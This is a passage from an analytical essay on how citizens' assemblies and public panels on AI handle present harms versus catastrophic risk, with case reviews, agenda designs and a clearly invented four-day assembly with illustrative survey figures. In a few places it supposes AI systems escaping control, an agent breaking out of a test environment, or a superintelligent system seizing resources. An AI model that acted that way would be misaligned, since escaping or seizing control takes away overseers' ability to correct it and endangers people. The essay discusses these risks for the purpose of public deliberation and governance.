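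On the last day, 3 November, the panel presented seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, and including the global south.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions, with evidence from scientists, ethicists, civil society and industry.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at home, at school and at work, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
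4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to pay for through a dedicated tax.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, in which the People's Panel itself would keep a part.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, whose contents could be shared when something goes wrong.

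None of these is about extinction or loss of control, although a global body could deal with both. The flight recorder shows that members had in mind accidents that people survive and can learn from, since a recorder is most useful when investigators can use it to prevent the next crash.

### Why the case cuts both ways

That same morning, members had also judged how well the AI Fringe and the Bletchley summit represented the public's concerns. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that they were glad the Bletchley declaration recognised the importance of AI safety and that people had compared it with safety in aviation and nuclear power. They wanted to hear more about the current harms of AI, particularly through social media, and about climate, the power of technologists and the role of citizens. They also wanted more about practical safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible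 weapon of mass destruction".

A critic could cite the panel as evidence for this charge. Before the week began, members asked whether AI could get into the wrong hands, and after four days they still wanted to know what anyone could do about the worst version of that danger. Their request did not become a recommendation. Connected by Data then edited the panel's chapter in the final report of the AI Fringe, and that chapter also omits the request. It proposes judging government policy by whether AI delivers public good, rather than by asking "Did we prevent the worst harms?"

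At least as much evidence counts against the charge. The members complained about both events, so they had not learned enough about practical safeguards even from a summit devoted to the most advanced AI. Davies published the request on the day they made it. The chapter also leaves out their request for more on climate, which an ethics-minded editor would have had no reason to suppress. Davies followed the members' answers by asking whether the public could help set the agenda of future summits, taking safety seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term".

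The request shows that a group of ordinary people can want more on both present harms and mass death. It concerned misuse, so it is not evidence that members were worried about machines escaping human control.

Connected by Data also ran a 45-minute workshop at a related event that week, where people designed an alternative to the Bletchley summit. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, reports that the organisers offered 12 themes from a parliamentary committee, including existential risk, along with a few of their own. Participants added more, then voted for people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture (companies gaining control of their regulators) and economic growth, none of which came from the committee's list. They did not choose existential risk, bias or privacy. The participants had chosen to attend a civil society forum, so their votes are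 no guide to public opinion. But the organisers did not exclude existential risk, since they offered it as a theme.

The People's Panel kept meeting monthly into 2024. In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the organisers asked future summits to hold a similar public review. Its members would hear about catastrophic risk whenever the summit covered it, whatever their convenor thought of the subject.

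### The defence of a present-harms agenda

Some organisers and campaigners would offer four main arguments for giving most of the time to present harms.

One reason for leaving out catastrophic risk is that deliberations have little time and decisions about AI depend on local detail. Tennison and Davies give the example of predictive policing, which people might accept for sending patrols to streets with many burglaries but not for increasing stop-and-search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minorities. Participants need time to learn who collects the data and how the police use it. The industry chapter in the AI Fringe's report adds that existential risks lie outside the public's "sphere of influence".

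Safety-minded people can reply that they are asking for only part of the programme. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* told sympathisers not to hijack assemblies or make them "all about Safety". *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are unsuited to diagnosing technical failures but very well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, which suggests how members could use that part. Lack of influence did not stop the People's Panel from asking for a global governing body, though it had no more power over global institutions than over OpenAI. However, a short session may leave members with little more than the opinion of whoever spoke last, as the Harvard event suggests.

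A second argument is that organisers have a duty to people whom AI is already harming. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 papers on AI safety names Black communities, although researchers have documented harms to them in health care, hiring and speech recognition. If experts ignore these people, a public deliberation may be one of the few places where anyone listens to them. Writing for AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object on moral grounds to calculations in which a tiny chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs every present injustice. In their view, a benefit elsewhere cannot offset a violation of somebody's basic rights.

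But a jury can care about extinction without doing that calculation. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would kill people alive now, and probably more of those with poor health care, so the duty to people already suffering is also a reason to protect them from it. *Whose Safety?* also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were about catastrophic risk. This complicates the idea that the two concerns compete, because research on catastrophe can hardly explain why safety researchers neglected Black communities.

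Distrust of companies is a third reason. Tennison and Davies think that describing AI as new, complex and at the "frontier" makes its creators look like the only people who understand it, which lets them set the terms of regulation. Müller and Spielkamp add that superintelligence is a convenient danger for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe unless AI escapes control, at which point they would no longer matter. *What Is AI Safety?* describes the related risk of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective rules.

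This argument leaves out the cost of prevention. A company forced to stop training its most powerful model, as the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted, would lose money immediately. Companies can also gain from keeping attention on the present, as Clegg, the Meta executive whom the panel heard on its first day, wanted to do. The industry chapter recommended that the government prioritise present-day concerns and present AI as "an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force", so that more people would adopt it. Distrust of companies is therefore a good reason to ask what each witness stands to gain, but not to prefer one subject over the other.

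Finally, Müller and Spielkamp question the evidence. They point out that the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, whereas a probability of extinction from AI comes from experts' personal judgement about something that has never happened. They also think these estimates favour dangers with a simple chain of causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could stop countries cooperating and leave them unable to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, but it gets far less attention.

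Safety-minded people usually reply with an argument that doesn't require a precise probability. A speaker at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, said that nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that will reliably behave as intended, and that companies competing to build more powerful systems may put winning ahead of safety. Jurors can question witnesses on both claims. The possibility that failing democracies could lead to catastrophe is also a reason to discuss catastrophic risk more broadly rather than exclude it.

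The fourth argument is the strongest defence, because jurors can't check the estimates. It justifies telling them that experts disagree and that the numbers are guesses, but it doesn't justify telling them nothing. Müller and Spielkamp, who want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", don't say that it does.

### What would prove exclusion

Suppose jurors ask on the first day whether people could lose control of AI, and the organisers promise a briefing on everything the jurors have raised. The next day's briefing then covers jobs and privacy but not loss of control, even though a qualified witness had offered to speak about it. That would be strong evidence of exclusion, and an email telling staff to avoid the subject would be even stronger evidence.

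A narrow remit is much weaker evidence for the charge. The US Public Assembly, for example, used "high risk" in a way that directed members towards other dangers, but there is no record that any member asked about extinction and was refused. If organisers turn away other subjects outside the remit, such as jobs, just as firmly, they are probably protecting the remit. The charge is also specifically about ethics-minded organisers, so a company that removed the subject to protect its sales would be evidence for a different explanation.

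The table applies this test to the cases with the most relevant records.

| Exercise | What participants raised | What organisers did | Evidence of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA jury, 2018 | Whether AI would stay narrow, become malicious or escape control | Presented human-level AI as decades away at best; kept jurors to their question; printed what they had asked | Weak, since jobs got similar treatment |
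| English juries, 2019 | Fear that robots might take over | Kept to the commissioners' question | Weak, since no record shows jurors asking for more |
| Survey with OpenAI, 2023 | A wish that humankind would not dabble in AI at all | Removed it as impossible to act on; kept statements about AI takeover | Partial, since the rule blocked a demand to stop AI but not the risk itself |
| People's Panel, 2023 | Whether AI could get into the wrong hands; later, safeguards against AI as a weapon | Showed members the Bletchley session; published the later request, but left it out of a chapter | Weak, since the chapter also left out climate |
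| Belgian panel, 2024 | Strong criticism of AI | Changed the choice of speakers | None on catastrophic risk, since no observer reports that members raised loss of control |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Concern about uncontrollable AI, in the survey beforehand | Asked about it in that survey; described no talk on it | Unclear, since nobody has named the theme that members dropped |

No case fully meets the test. The survey with OpenAI comes closest, because a rule made by the Collective Intelligence Project removed something a participant wrote. But the Project is a poor fit for the charge, since the Future of Life Institute helped fund the series that included the survey.

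The failure to find a clear case is only moderately reassuring, because organisers write most of the records. The change of speakers in Belgium is public knowledge because two outside researchers attended all three weekends. If an organiser elsewhere had quietly turned down a witness on loss of control, the published report would probably look the same as if the organiser had never thought of inviting one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need the questions that participants submitted, the early drafts of the briefing and the list of witnesses the organisers considered, and few organisers publish any of these.

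## Ways to put present harms and catastrophic risk on one agenda

An organiser who wants an assembly to discuss both kinds of risk can choose from at least five designs. Each addresses a different reason why catastrophic risk has been missing from past agendas.

| Design | What participants do | Problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranked list | Put present harms and catastrophic risks in a single order | Organisers ask about only one kind | Familiar harms take all the places that lead to recommendations |
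| Separate sessions with reserved time | Discuss each kind for a fixed number of hours | One subject uses up the time | Organisers decide how much time each subject deserves |
| Scenarios | Follow a story from a present harm to a catastrophe | Catastrophe seems unrelated to anything members know | A vivid story makes an unlikely chain of events seem likely |
| Review of a summit or scientific report | Judge what officials or scientists concluded | The convenor does not know the subject | Members inherit the gaps in somebody else's agenda |
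| A panel that writes its own remit | Choose the question after a first briefing | The commissioner's business sets the question | Members overlook what the briefing left out, or nobody in power wants their answer |

### Ranking, reserved time and members' own remits

A ranked list makes people consider both kinds of risk at once. *AI Governance*, from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, lists ethics, jobs, disinformation and existential threats together among the issues whose importance people dispute. But the pairwise survey with OpenAI showed that a high rank does not guarantee a recommendation, and a group may not have a consistent ranking.

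Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, explain the difficulty using a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose an assembly divides into three equal groups with these rankings:

- bias, jobs, loss of control
- jobs, loss of control, bias
- loss of control, bias, jobs

Two-thirds of the members prefer bias to jobs, two-thirds prefer jobs to loss of control, and two-thirds prefer loss of control to bias. If the organisers put two topics to a vote at a time and drop the loser, the winner depends on which pair they start with. Loss of control wins if the first vote is between bias and jobs, but bias wins if the first vote is between jobs and loss of control.

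This cannot happen if the options lie along a line, such as from less to more sharing of tax revenue between towns, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar and colleagues found that the share of participants whose preferences on tax-sharing fitted this pattern rose from 52% to 80%. Kinds of AI risk have no obvious order like this, so organisers cannot count on discussion to remove the problem. They should publish members' individual rankings as well as the final list.

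Reserving time for each subject keeps the two from competing, but only if every member attends every session. Britain's climate assembly had such a wide net zero remit that the organisers divided its 108 members at random into three topic groups. Members then voted on some recommendations without having taken part in the discussions behind them, and only a third of the assembly voted on others. According to *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021), this reduced members' learning, their support for the recommendations and the assembly's influence on parliament and government. An AI assembly that sent half its members to discuss bias and half to discuss extinction would probably have the same problems.

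*The Scope of Climate Assemblies* recommends setting the remit in two steps. The commissioner chooses a broad policy area on which it wants advice, and members settle the exact question once they have some initial information. A ministry might ask how the government should manage the risks of AI, then let members decide which risks to address. This gives the commissioner less control over the agenda but keeps the advice within the area it asked about. Members are unlikely to choose a subject they have never heard of, so their choice depends heavily on the first briefing.

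### Reviews and global proposals

A panel can also take its agenda from an official event or document, as the People's Panel did from the Bletchley summit. Members reviewing the International AI Safety Report would have to consider loss of control, whatever the convenor's interests, because the report covers it. But if a panel reviewed a summit that dealt only with investment in AI, its members would have to notice for themselves that both kinds of risk were missing.

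Such a review was one of five options for global deliberation that Connected by Data set out in 2024. The others were an independent global assembly, a series of dialogues around the world, an online process that combines many people's views, and adding AI as a topic to deliberations on other subjects. An independent assembly would have the most freedom to consider both kinds of risk. Adding AI to a deliberation on health or climate would be cheaper, but members would tend to focus on AI's effects on that subject.

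In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), Davies and three co-authors develop the idea of linking public deliberation to international meetings. They want the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", where officials would hear and respond to the results of deliberations from across the world. Funders would support community assemblies and the institutions that connect them, and practitioners would share good briefing material. Many existing processes could be connected this way. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a case book of more than 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants.

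The proposal followed the creation of a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, which first met in July 2026. Davies (2026) reports in *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* that practitioners and funders held a workshop that month at the UN's Geneva offices to plan for the city's 2027 AI summit. Docking points would give assemblies someone to receive their recommendations, which the Swiss members lacked when they considered foreign AI companies. But docking points would not ensure a balanced agenda, because a summit without a session on catastrophic risk might have nowhere to receive recommendations about it.

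Landemore proposes a faster start, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. Someone who had lost a job to AI and someone afraid of extinction could both answer these questions, so organisers would not have to add either concern to the agenda separately. But the companies would be consulting the public about their own products. Landemore also acknowledges that AI models can compress the diversity of human values when they summarise people's answers, and sees the later discussions as a way to correct this.

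### From present harms to catastrophe

Organisers could also connect the subjects by asking whether present harms might lead to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as when a superintelligent system seizes the resources it needs for its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

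Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

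Mini-publics already discuss most of the story's elements. A member who knows about deepfakes could start with them and ask how much worse a blackout would be if nobody believed emergency broadcasts. This could help members think about a loss of control over AI, which nobody has experienced.

It is hard to show that the collapse would be permanent, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread globally, but weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and calls for simulations to test the accumulative hypothesis.

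A convenor could misuse the distinction by counting any discussion of bias as a discussion of catastrophic risk, which would keep sudden loss of control off the agenda. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study both routes to catastrophe, and an assembly would need at least one scenario for each.

Scenarios also influence what people can think of. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a citizens' jury that used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to discuss a technology that did not yet exist. The jury's organisers studied both what jurors concluded and how the method shaped what they could imagine and decide. One precaution would be to stop the story at each step, because a story that seems convincing as a whole might contain a step that nobody could defend. At each stop, members could ask whether anything similar has happened, what could have prevented the next step and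 whether people could still recover.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Members can make recommendations without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps use what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. It suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible.

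They suggest four areas where the camps could cooperate: how scientists publish research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that governments or companies use to shape people's behaviour. On the last of these, one person may object to advertisers manipulating people today, while another fears that a future government could use the same tools to keep its values in force permanently. Both could support a law requiring anyone who uses such tools to disclose them.

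The People's Panel's "black box flight recorder" would also be relevant to both present harms and catastrophic risk. If a hospital's AI system denied a patient treatment, or a company's AI agent broke out of a test environment, investigators would need to know what the system did and what information it had. Jurors worried about loss of control could therefore support the recorder alongside jurors who think extinction is impossible but care about cases like the patient's.

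The camps' concerns conflict over whether to publish model weights. Because published weights can't be recalled, a member worried about AI-designed pathogens has reason to oppose publication, while one worried about monopolies, or about poorer countries' access to AI, may favor it. A compromise might allow publication unless a model exceeds a certain level of danger in tests. Members would then have to agree on that level, which would revive their disagreement about the risks.

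Kasirzadeh's two types of risk create a similar tension. Decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, much like international control of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Kasirzadeh thinks governments can combine the two approaches. They probably can, but a central body with the power to stop AI development would worry people who fear surveillance and concentrated power.

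Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement without shared reasons may break down when circumstances change, and that settling on a policy too soon may prevent people from discovering a better one. Their warning about vague principles is the most useful for an assembly, because nearly every member could vote for "responsible AI" without requiring anyone to do anything. A recommendation to install flight recorders should therefore specify which systems need them, who may read the data and when.

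### Choosing questions that members can answer

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* divides an assembly's possible work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it should accept, because these are moral judgements and there is usually time to think. The essay's example is the French climate convention, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into proposals while considering who should bear the costs.

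Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Investigators need specialised knowledge and usually have to work quickly, whereas an assembly often meets over weeks or months. Giving members all the technical details could also spread dangerous information.

Choosing an emergency response is a harder case because officials need to act quickly but also need democratic authority. The essay's solution is for an assembly to set limits in advance. For example, members could decide whether a government may shut down an AI system that hospitals depend on if it behaves dangerously. This question suits a joint agenda because members would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against harm to patients.

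The remaining task is to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This suits assemblies because members again apply shared values and can check whether officials stayed within the limits. An assembly could do this after either a wrongful arrest or an AI system's escape.

### An invented four-day assembly

An invented example shows how organisers could combine several of these designs and measure the effect of the agenda. An assembly has 128 members, chosen by lot and seated at 16 tables of eight. The organisers randomly assign half the tables to discuss present harms first and the other half to discuss catastrophic risk first.

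| Day | Tables 1 to 8 | Tables 9 to 16 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down concerns in private; first survey | The same | 1 |
| 1 | How AI works and what experts dispute | The same | 4 |
| 1 | Choose two issues within each kind of risk | The same | 2 |
| 2 | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | 6 |
| 2 | Provisional recommendations; second survey | The same | 1 |
| 3 | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | 6 |
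| 3 | Provisional recommendations; third survey | The same | 1 |
| 4 | Policies that serve both concerns or set them against each other | The same | 2 |
| 4 | Any issue that members vote to reopen | The same | 1 |
| 4 | Drafting and final votes | The same | 3 |
| 4 | Check the record of issues set aside | The same | 1 |

Each witness speaks to one half of the members on the second day and to the other half on the third, using the same slides. All members discuss both subjects before the final votes, unlike the members of the British climate assembly.

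The organisers also publish a record of every issue that anyone raised and the assembly did not pursue. These are some invented entries.

| Issue | Members who raised it | Who set it aside | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping all AI development | 11 | Members, day 1 | Lost the vote on which issues to discuss |
| AI companions for children | 17 | Members, day 1 | Merged with harm to mental health |
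| Whether AI can suffer | 4 | Organisers, day 1 | Outside the remit |
| Pathogens designed with AI | 9 | Organisers, day 3 | No witness available |

Outsiders could use this record to tell a fair vote from a decision by the organisers. The last entry would need more detail, because "no witness available" could mean that three biologists declined or that nobody invited one. If the Swiss organisers had kept such a record, readers would know which theme their members dropped.

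Farrar and colleagues provide a precedent for randomizing the order of topics. In their 2002 poll, held over a weekend, 16 small groups discussed two local issues, the future of an airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half the groups began with the airport and half with tax revenue. The 133 participants answered the same questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

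After one session, people who had discussed tax revenue had moved 0.31 towards sharing it voluntarily, on a scale from −1 to 1. The others had hardly moved, but they moved 0.32 once they discussed it too. Views on the airport changed less, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought more about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles in the previous year, while only seven had mentioned tax-sharing. If the same holds for AI, a session on loss of control may change people's opinions more than one on jobs.

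In the invented assembly, the surveys ask which issues deserve a recommendation. Suppose they produce these percentages.

| Issue | Order of topics | Before discussion | After day 2 | After day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Present harms first | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic risk first | 31% | 58% | 55% |
| Biased decisions | Present harms first | 52% | 70% | 66% |
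| Biased decisions | Catastrophic risk first | 50% | 47% | 64% |

After the second day, 28% of the members who have discussed only present harms want a recommendation on loss of control, compared with 58% of those who have discussed catastrophic risk. The first group is in much the same position as members of most past assemblies, so the 30-point gap is an estimate of how much the agenda affects support for such a recommendation. The provisional recommendations would show whether the agenda also changes what members write.

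The figures for bias test the distraction argument in a real discussion. The gap is 23 points, but most of it comes from an 18-point rise in support among people who discussed present harms. Among those who discussed catastrophic risk, support fell by only three points, or two people. A fall of 20 points would have been a good reason to worry about distraction.

By the end of the third day, everyone has discussed both subjects, and the gap on loss of control has narrowed from 30 points to five. If it had stayed at 30, the final recommendations would depend heavily on which subject came first, and the organisers would have to say so.

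An assembly of this size can detect only large effects. With 64 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 points. People at the same table also influence one another, so their answers contain less information than separate interviews would. If the correlation between tablemates' answers is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7,

and the margin rises to about 21 points. The 30-point gap exceeds this, but the final five-point gap may mean nothing. Four such assemblies would halve the margin to about 11 points. Members may also talk across the two halves at lunch, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the agenda's effect.

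### Does equal time imply equal evidence?

A critic could object that giving each subject six hours suggests the evidence for extinction is as strong as the evidence for wrongful arrests. Journalists made a similar mistake when they gave equal time to climate scientists and people who denied climate change.

The comparison is not exact, because those two sides gave rival answers to one question, while present harms and catastrophic risk are different subjects and both can be real. People may also need more time to understand an unfamiliar subject, however weak the evidence turns out to be. But members will probably take the timetable as a sign of what the organisers consider important. Organisers should therefore explain how they divided the time, and witnesses should say whether each claim rests on past events, laboratory tests or expert judgement. An organiser who still thinks equal time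 is misleading could reserve four hours for catastrophic risk and eight for present harms. Most past assemblies reserved no time for catastrophic risk, which also gave members an impression of what mattered.

False balance is a greater danger within the session on catastrophic risk. If members heard only from one speaker who expects extinction and one who dismisses it, they would learn little about the views in between, including those of the many researchers who think the probability is low but worth reducing.

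### Breadth and depth

Discussion of a combined agenda can also become shallow. Members of the invented assembly have about three hours for each of their four chosen issues, a small fraction of the time the English jurors had for one. The British climate assembly met over six weekends, yet its troubles are real evidence for this objection.

It helps to limit the number of issues and to ask participants for judgements about acceptable risk instead of detailed regulations. Three hours might be enough to decide whether companies should have to prove that they can shut down a powerful AI system, but it would not be enough to write the test for this.

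Another way is to have one body choose the topics and others deliberate on them in detail. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council chooses topics and commissions a separate assembly on each. A similar council for AI could compare present harms and catastrophic risks every year, then commission one assembly on hiring software and another on open weights, each lasting several weekends. This would cost more than a single assembly, and the council could still neglect catastrophic risk year after year. But its members would have made that choice after considering both, and could reverse it the next year.
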